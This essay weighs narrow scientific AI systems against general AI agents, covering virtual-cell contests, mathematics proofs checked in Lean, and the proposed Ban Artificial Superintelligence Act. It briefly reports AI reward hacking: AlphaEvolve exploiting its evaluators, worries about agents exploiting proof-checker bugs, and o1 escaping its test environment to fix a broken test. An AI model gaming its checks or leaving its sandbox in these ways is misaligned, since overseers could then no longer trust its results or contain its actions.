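The Arc Institute in California runs an annual Virtual Cell Challenge inspired by CASP, according to *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*. Over 300 teams submitted final entries in 2025. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all the models did worse than a simple baseline at predicting gene activity. They did better at identifying which genes would change. One team showed that making all the predicted changes larger raised one of the scores, an exploit much like those AlphaEvolve found in its evaluators.

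The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict responses in cell types they had seen only in their normal state (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). This is closer to what biologists need, because they can't grow or alter many types of human cell in the laboratory.

Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399. Illumina (2026) credits the win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge collection of perturbation data. Two independent researchers came second with 0.3348, using only public data that they combined from 128 studies. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the leading teams took results from real experiments on other cells and adjusted them. They could do this because public data on one common cell line already covered 277 of the 300 test genes.

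The models learned what cells have in common better than how they differ, so their adjustments for cell type were weak. When the same gene was turned down in different types of cell, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the leading models predicted 0.77 to 0.89. A typical perturbation clearly changed 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models still add little to measurements from another cell line.

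The biggest advance came on 1 December 2026, when *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) presented a model from Google DeepMind and its university partners. CellGemma learned from 564 million cell profiles and then from experiments with 15,905 perturbations. It predicts how a cell's response will differ from the average response, so it can't score well by repeating the average. Across 32 test settings, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

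The researchers also used CellGemma to choose compounds that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. Some worked in the laboratory, though the effects varied between cell lines. This is good evidence that the predictions can be useful, even though the model misses half of the achievable signal. CellGemma is a less clear example of a narrow system than AlphaFold because it is a language model whose vocabulary includes genes.

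Narrow systems may still solve the problem in cell biology. Protein prediction took 26 years from the first CASP to AlphaFold 2's success, and the cell contest is only two years old. But cell biology shows that a field can have a clear question and plenty of data and still lack the right data or an agreed way to score results.

### How much one faster step helps

A simple formula gives the effect of a faster step on a whole project. Suppose a share *s* of the project's time goes on work that AI makes *k* times faster. That work now takes *s*/*k* of the original time, and the rest still takes 1 − *s*, so:

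speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the share of a project that doesn't get faster limits the speed-up of the whole. If a step takes 10% of a project's time and AI makes it 10 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.9 + 0.01) = 1.10. If tools make 80% of the work 10 times faster, the factor is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) = 3.57.

| Share of the work | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
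|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 16.8 | 20 |

In a ten-year project, doing a step that takes 10% of the time instantly saves one year, while doing 80% of the work twice as fast saves four. Speeding up most of the work therefore matters more than excelling at a single step, which weakens the argument that AlphaFold shows tools are sufficient. This is also consistent with Hill and Stein's work, which did not find a clear rise in early drug research.

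*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with a more general model. Jones gives AlphaFold as an example of a huge gain on a narrow set of tasks that does little for drug design as a whole. The model's three main quantities are the share of tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Amdahl's law is the case where that bottleneck has one particular strength. Jones cites estimates from hundreds of fields whose median is close to that strength, though they come from differences between people on research teams, not between machines.

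In Jones's model, a laboratory can also move money between tasks, which makes the gains larger. If AI instantly does work that takes a third of the budget, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5. The laboratory can then spend the saved third on the remaining work, making that 1.5 times faster as well, so the total speed-up is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. This works only if extra money speeds up the remaining steps, as it can when it pays for more chemists. It doesn't help when a clinical trial has to wait for patients' disease to progress.

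In one of Jones's examples, machines already do half of all research tasks, and their ability becomes unlimited. If they also take over a quarter of the tasks people still do, research becomes at most 4 times faster. If they take over 90% of those tasks, it becomes at most 225 times faster. To make research 10 times faster, they would have to take over roughly half of the tasks people still do.

Amdahl's law can also understate a tool's benefit, because it assumes the project still needs the same steps. A tool that doubled the share of drugs that succeed in clinical trials would halve the number of attempts needed for each success, without making any trial shorter. The Arc Institute hopes a virtual cell will do this by identifying ineffective or harmful drugs early.

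### Whether many tools could cover most of the work

Advocates of AI tools can reply that nobody expects AlphaFold to do everything. Von Wendt, for example, proposed many narrow systems working together. The formula partly supports this reply. Suppose eight tools each make a different 10% of a project 10 times faster. The first cuts the total time from 100% to 91%, which makes the project only 1.10 times faster. But the eighth cuts it from 37% to 28%, which makes the project 1.32 times faster than it was with seven. Each tool speeds up the project more when the others are already in use, so the small effect of one tool on its own is a poor guide to what a full set could do.

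However, the tools also have to work together. Someone has to check each result, put it into a form the next tool can use, and decide what to do when two tools give conflicting results. If this adds 1% of the original project time for each of the eight tools, the total rises from 28% to 36% and the speed-up falls from 3.57 to 2.78.

Ordinary software can connect some of the steps, as it did at A-Lab, where the builders knew the order in advance. Even there, outside chemists were the ones who questioned what the robots had made. When the next step depends on an unexpected result, the work needs a person or a general agent.

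People would also still have to choose the questions. Hassabis told Manyika that "asking the right question is the hardest part of science", and that he expects hypotheses to come from human experts for the next decade or so. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, his slides for an economics conference, Oettl (2026) similarly describes AI as an aid to human judgement, not a full replacement for it. Choosing questions may take little of a project's time, but a bad choice can waste the rest. Advocates of tools may not see this reliance on people as a drawback, since they want people to stay in charge of such decisions, but it means research can go only as fast as people can make them.

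Replacing AI tools with general agents could save more time in some fields than in others. Oettl points out that software developers can test a program on a computer, so AI can repeat the whole cycle of design and testing thousands of times. Drugs and computer chips need physical tests. In software, waiting for a person could therefore become the main delay, and agents could save a lot of time. In drug development, they would save a smaller share, because a clinical trial takes just as long whether a person or an agent plans it.

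## Comparing narrow systems with general AI agents

General agents should save the most time where a computer can check the work, and mathematics is the extreme case because proofs require no laboratory work. Mathematics also allows the most direct comparison, since narrow systems and general models have entered the same contest and worked on some of the same open problems.

### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

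At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's best school students attempt six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, handles only plane geometry. It has a deduction engine, which works out what follows from the facts in a diagram, and a language model, which adds to the diagram. Suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine can't prove this until the model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match too. DeepMind trained the model on 100 million computer-generated examples. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems, while the best earlier program had solved 10.

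AlphaProof covers other kinds of problem and writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called Lean's kernel checks every step, so a proof with a gap fails. AlphaProof's network generates possible steps, a search tries them out, and reinforcement learning like AlphaZero's makes the network more likely to choose steps that led to complete proofs. To get enough training problems, DeepMind used a Gemini model to translate about a million from ordinary language into Lean.

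| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Google's Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver, one point short of gold) | 35 (gold) | 35 (gold) |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Form of the question | People translated it into formal language | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
| Time | From seconds to three days per problem | The students' time limit | The students' time limit |
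| Who marked the proofs | Olympiad experts, after a computer check | The contest's official graders | Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI |

Within a year, general language models had outperformed the specialized systems, working faster and without needing the problems translated into a formal language. But the two kinds of system were given different problems, and Google had given Deep Think extra training in theorem proving and a collection of good solutions to learn from. The specialized systems also kept the advantage that a computer had already verified their proofs, while people had to read the general models' proofs line by line.

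### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether they allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that they do. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite.

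On 1 September, OpenAI set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and on some easier problems. The agents ran on an unreleased model and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. One of the easier problems was the Navier–Stokes problem applied to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours.

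Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff asked different groups of agents to try different approaches, and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra, a model already on sale, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

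People chose the problem and decided where to concentrate the effort, but the agents found the argument. The agents may also have had an indirect advantage. OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It later traced the rumour to unpublished work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. A long search is easier to justify when people believe a solution is within reach, as Kauers and Moosbauer did when they looked for a method with 47 multiplications. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

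Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent almost a year on related problems, with a lot of help from Claude and Codex. Their September proof showed that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Tao (2026) traces its strategy to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who build a flow in stages by adding small, rapid ripples that the larger flow amplifies until they dominate. AI helped extend this idea to smooth forces.

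In November, the pair went further than OpenAI by proving that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. They also published a proof for the unforced Euler equations with Matei Coiculescu. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the Euler proof as readable but the Navier–Stokes paper as only technically readable, and says the latter needs more work before it is a proper professional proof. AI did much of the work on both proofs, and both have Lean versions.

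At the same time, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar were applying a narrow system to the unforced Euler problem. They used a physics-informed neural network, which is trained by adjusting its output until it nearly satisfies a set of equations. Tao (2026) writes that it found a promising candidate for a blowup that looked stable in numerical tests, but that a rigorous proof might still take enormous effort. OpenAI's agents produced a proof. The network was built to find candidates, and turning one into a proof requires different skills, such as choosing a strategy, proving many intermediate results and repairing the ones that fail. However, Alpöge and Buckmaster's unforced Navier–Stokes proof also starts from an approximate numerical solution, so narrow numerical tools may still contribute to such proofs.

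### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628, which is 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that, for primes up to any given number, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of that number. The square root of a million is 1,000.

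On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and of a more general version, made with an internal Anthropic model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found the right setting for trying them on the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him near the finish. Among other things, it decided how many times to repeat a key construction called a theta lift, proposing a chain of √*X* of them for a sum of length *X*.

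Alpöge's timeline starts with a result from OpenAI's model, published on 6 October, and ends on 16 November. The approach was very different from that of the 10,000 agents. An expert closely guided a general model, which took over more of the work as the proof developed.

The proof exists only as 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could referee that in the ordinary way, yet mathematicians confirmed it within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

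1. **The statement.** Experts had already vetted the formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
3. **The match.** Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not some easier one.
4. **The steps.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

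The last check matters because AI is also good at finding bugs in proof checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and similar programs in 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, much as AlphaEvolve exploited its evaluators. Breitner, who wrote one of the two verified checkers, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

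### What a Lean check leaves open

A Lean check confirms a theorem, but it may not show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0 instead of 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean accepted a different proof from the one they had supplied.

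Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. To control a given number of derivatives, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean estimate needs five. Another bound has a different form and proof in Lean. They argue that mathematicians still have to referee the paper, because Lean has not checked the version of the method that readers would learn from it. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

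Understanding is a further step and usually a slower one. Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to digest the Riemann proof. General models can already help people find mistakes. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that tries to prove the same theorem. Torres recounts that within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

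### What a proof costs

OpenAI's executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) that the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes work used 130 billion of those tokens, or 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents, which would cost $6.5 million at the same price.

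Most results are far cheaper. In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most took one prompt to one agent, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000.

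| OpenAI's October results | Share of the 372 |
|---|---|
| Full solutions, by OpenAI's count | 63% |
| Solutions to special cases only | 27% |
| Complete Lean proof supplied | 42% |
| Withdrawn by 10 October | 3 results, or 0.8% |
| Repaired by 10 October | 14 results, or 3.8% |

The withdrawal rate was low after four days, but more errors could surface in the 58% without a complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues add that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts is harsher in *This is normal bad work* (2026), where she objects to serious errors, missing credit for other people's ideas, and OpenAI's decision to spread the results over 719 files. Proofs have become easy to produce, but other people still have to spend time working out what is new in them.

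Once built, narrow systems such as GraphCast cost much less per answer. They are also more predictable. AlphaFold gives a structure and confidence scores for almost any protein, while OpenAI's model failed on about nine in ten of the October problems. But people have to build a narrow system for each kind of problem, whereas OpenAI's model worked on the 372 without a separate system for each.

### Proteins, materials and weather

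The leading predictors in the physical sciences are still specialized systems, including DeepMind's hurricane model and the protein predictors at the latest CASP. A general language model trained on every meteorology textbook would still lack the decades of weather data used to train GraphCast. CellGemma comes closest to an exception because it is a language model, but its developers had to train it on cell data.

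Materials science has the same division of labour. A general agent can read papers, suggest a compound and write the code for a calculation. But it still needs density functional theory (DFT), or a neural network trained on DFT results, to estimate the crystal's energy, and a furnace to find out whether the crystal forms.

General agents can use specialist models as tools, as a human researcher would. In the Virtual Lab, which James Zou's group at Stanford and its partners described in *Nature* in 2025, several copies of a language model acted as a lead scientist, specialists and a critic. Human researchers asked them to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against new variants of the coronavirus. The agents' plan was to modify four known nanobodies, using the protein language model ESM to suggest mutations, a version of AlphaFold to predict how the nanobody would fit the virus, and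 the physics-based program Rosetta to estimate how strongly it would bind. Researchers made 92 of the designs. More than 90% could be produced in soluble form, and two bound better to a recent variant while still binding to the original virus.

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses results. In 2025 its agents looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. They proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do so. People tested the drugs on cells, and Robin used the data to plan the next experiments. It eventually picked ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Laboratory tests confirmed that the drug increased debris clearance in cells, but they did not show that it preserves sight.

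In a third system, robots did most of the experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in early 2026 that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find cheaper ways of making a protein outside living cells. The model designed a batch of reactions, robots ran them, and the model used the measurements to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the cost of making the protein was 40% below the previous best. The experiment covered only one protein, and a conventional optimisation program might also have done well with 36,000 reactions to learn from.

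These agents did work that no narrow predictor does, including choosing an approach and deciding what to try next. But the evidence doesn't show how much the agents added, because the researchers didn't compare them with a team of people who had the same specialist tools and laboratory budget.

### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, general agents have overtaken narrow systems wherever a computer can check the answer, and doing without them is already a large and growing disadvantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". The speed of change supports this reading. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that a language model first solved a fairly famous problem only six months before the Riemann proof. Before that proof,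 experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

The claim has limits, though. Random search still holds records for matrix multiplication, so narrow methods remain competitive when people can define the search tightly. Williams also suggests that the ability to prove great theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Even a famous theorem can have little immediate practical value. Five days before OpenAI announced its result, Tao (2026) wrote that an answer to the Navier–Stokes question would not radically change how scientists model weather or climate, because they already know from experience what their simulations can do. So far, the clearest loss from forgoing these agents would be in pure mathematics. A larger loss may be in software, which is easy to test and which almost every science needs.

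The other reading starts from the physical sciences, where narrow systems make the predictions and the pace of progress depends on experiments, so a world without general agents would lose less. This reading is well supported for now, but it understates how much agents could help build narrow systems. GraphCast and AlphaFold are software that people spent years designing and testing. An agent that can write and test code could help build many more systems like them, and could find suitable problems that nobody has had time to work on. Forgoing agents might therefore mean fewer narrow systems as well.

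Both readings can be right about their own fields. Opponents of superintelligence also need to know which property of the general systems produced the gain. The Navier–Stokes agents were highly capable and general, and they worked for days with only occasional direction, which is close to the combination that Aguirre wants to prevent. Alpöge's work with Claude also relied on a general model, but an expert directed it for months. Requiring people to stay closely involved at every stage might rule out the first way of working but preserve much of the second, while allowing only narrow systems would rule out both.

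### What a fair comparison would need

The Navier–Stokes result can't show that a narrow system would have failed, because no narrow system had a similar budget. The academics with the physics-informed network were competing with a company that could spend millions of dollars in a week. Companies have also moved their best people towards general models, as DeepMind did when it broke up the AlphaFold team, so part of the recent gap may be due to where the money and talent went.

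In a fair test in mathematics, the organisers would take a few hundred open problems, chosen by people who don't work for any of the competitors, and assign them at random to four kinds of team with equal budgets: mathematicians with ordinary software, mathematicians with a specialised Lean prover like AlphaProof, mathematicians directing a general model, and general agents working alone. Comparing the second and third would show what generality adds, and comparing the third and fourth would show what autonomy adds. The organisers would have to count failed attempts and expert hints, and judge every proof by the same standard. In biology, they would give every team the same specialist predictors and number of experiments, and score the teams on results that nobody had yet measured.

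Equal funding is hard to define because a general model's training cost is spread over everything people use it for. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and a narrow system for one kind of problem costs $5 million. If people use the general model for 1,000 kinds of problem, the training cost per kind is $1 million, a fifth of the cost of a narrow system. If it is useful for only 100 kinds, the cost per kind is $10 million, and the narrow systems are cheaper.

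## Judging whether a world of AI tools could last

Even if narrow systems could do most of what science needs, a world of AI tools would last only if companies, laboratories and governments kept choosing tools over agents, whether for a few decades or permanently.

### Why agents might displace tools

In 2016, Gwern argued that tools would lose to agents because agents act faster and learn better.

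The speed argument is an application of Amdahl's law. Suppose an AI trading program needs a person's approval for each trade, and the person accounts for half the delay. Speeding up the program can then make trading at most twice as fast. As the program improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so the owner gains more by removing the person, even if the program is worse in other ways.

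People may also stop being useful for checking an AI's work. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare the opening moves.

Gwern argues that an agent can direct its own learning by choosing which examples to study, how long to spend on each, and what data to collect next. There is also a short proof that the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing but report. Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also doesn't compare the agents and tools that people have built, and no general agent has replaced GraphCast.

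### Checking Gwern's argument against the science systems

The pressure to remove people depends on how much of the delay they cause. If AlphaEvolve tested 5,000 programs in a search and a person took five minutes to approve each one, the approvals would take 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. DeepMind lets the search run without these approvals, and engineers check the final program. But a biologist who spends a week thinking about an AlphaFold prediction before a six-month experiment makes the project only about 4% longer. Gwern's speed argument is therefore strong for software and mathematics and much weaker for laboratory science.

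GNoME gives the learning argument good support, since its hit rate rose sharply as it trained on DFT results for crystals it had selected. AlphaDev also learned from its own attempts. Yet neither system acts outside its computer or pursues an open-ended goal. Gwern counts choosing data as a kind of agency, but it isn't the kind that worries Aguirre, so a system can have much of this learning advantage and still be a tool.

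AlphaFold and GraphCast succeeded using mostly fixed records of proteins and weather, and language models get much of their ability from predicting a fixed collection of text. Some people conclude that tools and agents will specialise, with large predictive models doing most of the difficult reasoning and agents using them where action is needed.

That division would not keep general models from becoming agents. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI giving outside programmers access to a language model, someone connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it run by itself. Nobody could do this with AlphaFold, because it can only produce protein structures. A world of narrow tools would therefore be easier to maintain than one that also allowed general question-answering systems.

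Companies have commercial reasons to turn general models into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that customers want agents. It also argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not engineers intend this. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This evidence is about language models and doesn't suggest that a better weather model would start to pursue goals.

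### Whether usefulness and danger go together

Another objection is that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general agents that can replace workers in many kinds of job. Medical progress depends on other industries as well as on discoveries. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners common, because the scanners also required things like large plants for liquefying helium. By the same reasoning, better medical AI alone won't cure cancer. General agents could speed up manufacturing and distribution too, but people fear them for the same abilities that would make them so useful. On this view, removing the danger would also remove much of the benefit.

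AlphaFold's record somewhat supports the first part of this objection. Hill and Stein found no detectable rise in early drug research after its release, although their estimate was imprecise. But nobody has measured how much general agents improve health, so the comparison is still a forecast. The MRI example applies to agents to some extent, since they too would have to wait for people or robots to build the plants.

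The second part is harder to test. Removing people from the work is dangerous in every field, but the time it saves varies widely. An unsupervised agent would save little time in a clinical trial. In mathematics the gain can be large, as it was for OpenAI's 10,000 agents. But Alpöge got a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while closely guiding Claude. Few supervisors are as expert as Alpöge, and Claude did much of the later work. Still, people can sometimes keep much of the benefit while giving the AI less autonomy.

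Aguirre accepts that cures would come more slowly, but replies in *Keep the Future Human* that even the best medicine would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society. Waiting also leaves the option of building AGI later. A member of the Foresight Institute project similarly said AI tools preserve "option value", because society could first adapt to them and prepare for AGI.

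This reply depends on how much waiting would reduce the chance of catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would prevent 20 million deaths a year that tools could not, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Waiting a year would then save lives on average only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points (20 million divided by 8 billion).

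| Length of delay | Deaths that superintelligence would have prevented | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 100 million | 1.25 percentage points |
| 15 years | 300 million | 3.75 percentage points |
| 50 years | 1 billion | 12.5 percentage points |

Waiting 15 years would be well worth it if it cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 2%, but not if it cut the chance only to 8%. Counting future generations would make waiting look much better, because a catastrophe would prevent them from living.

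The results from AlphaFold and the other systems are relevant to the second column, since better tools leave fewer deaths for superintelligence to prevent. They don't show how much safer AGI would be after a delay. The calculation also assumes that everyone waits. If someone secretly built an unsafe superintelligence in the tenth year, people would have suffered most of the harm from the delay and gained little safety from it.

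### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow

A law meant to preserve a world of AI tools would have to define which systems count as tools. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most prominent attempt, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the act would ban both systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

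An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had a lower threshold. It included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would have covered more general models, but still not AlphaFold.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department.

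A separate ban covers systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

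- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving people
- modifying its own functions

The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called dangerous in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, three weeks before the bill came out.

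By a rough calculation, AlphaFold and GraphCast are far below the computing threshold. A generous estimate for chips of their generation is 3 × 10^14 operations per second each. At that rate, GraphCast's 32 chips would have done about 2 × 10^22 operations in four weeks, around 1/430 of the number needed to trigger the pause. AlphaFold's 128 processor cores would have done less than 4 × 10^22 in the 11 days it took to train one network.

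| System | Better than people at most tasks? | Over 10^25 operations? | Precursor characteristic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | No | No | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | No | No | Probably not, unless predicting protein shapes counts as help with biological weapons |
| AlphaChip | No | No | Possibly, if AI research includes designing AI chips |
| AlphaEvolve | No | Probably, because of its Gemini models | Probably, because it speeds up AI training |

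GraphCast would almost certainly be lawful under the bill, and so would AlphaFold on any ordinary reading. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs".

AlphaEvolve is the hard case for a ban on systems that automate or greatly accelerate research. Its makers could argue that it isn't a great acceleration, since it reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%. But Reason points out that "greatly" applies only to accelerating research, so a system that automates research could be illegal however small its effect. AlphaEvolve automates part of the work of writing and testing code for AI training. A ban would also stop it from searching for better programs in many other fields.

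The pause could affect AlphaEvolve through its language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google has not published how many operations it used to train the model, but the figure is probably above 10^25. If the pause stopped only the development of new models, Google might be able to keep using Gemini 2.0 Pro. A version of FunSearch with a small code model would stay below the threshold, though it could still count as a precursor if someone used it to improve AI training.

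A narrow system can also be difficult to classify. AlphaChip can't hold a conversation or choose a goal, but it automates one step in designing the chips that Google uses to train AI. A court would have to decide whether that step is part of AI research and development. Legislators would therefore need to specify whether the law restricts a system based on its general capabilities or on what people use it for.

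Reason also objects that the sponsors have described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. This is a fair reading, but the effect may be deliberate rather than a drafting mistake, because Sanders and Casar want to stop the leading companies. The vague wording is a bigger problem for people who build tools. "Could lead to" is very broad, the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, and criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A small laboratory might abandon a harmless project rather than risk prosecution.

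### What a treaty would have to restrict

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) has drafted a treaty with a different kind of rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require countries to stop research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

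Training another GraphCast would do neither, so weather forecasting is again a clear case. AlphaEvolve's work on computer code is harder to judge. Suppose inspectors enforce a limit on training by counting operations, and a new algorithm gets the same result with half as many. A developer can then stay within the limit while training a model that would previously have needed twice the permitted number of operations. After three such improvements, the model could be one that would have needed eight times the permitted number. AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication kernels made each run faster without reducing the number of operations, but searches for more efficient training methods would threaten the agreement even if each was an ordinary narrow project.

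Unlike the bill's list of precursors, which applies to systems, the treaty's prohibition applies to research, so it could allow people to use AlphaEvolve to look for better cap sets but not for better ways to train AI. That would preserve more of the scientific benefit, but inspectors would need to know how people were using the system.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a law can't wait to see whether a system causes human extinction. It recommends clear thresholds and strict liability, which applies even when a developer meant no harm, and notes that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors. The limit of 10^25 operations is clear, but it is only a proxy for danger, and a worse one as training gets more efficient. A phrase such as "could lead to" superintelligence can cover new methods, but developers can't easily tell in advance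 whether they are breaking the law. Strict liability would make that uncertainty riskier for them.

### Whether governments would keep the limits

The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar proposed that the new Congress prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He said this ban might win support from some Republicans.

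Critics disagree about which part of the bill goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be needed, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that banning advances in AI would slow medical and scientific breakthroughs. This objection hardly applies to AlphaFold and GraphCast, which the bill would leave alone, but it applies much more to general agents and hybrid systems, which would be lost.

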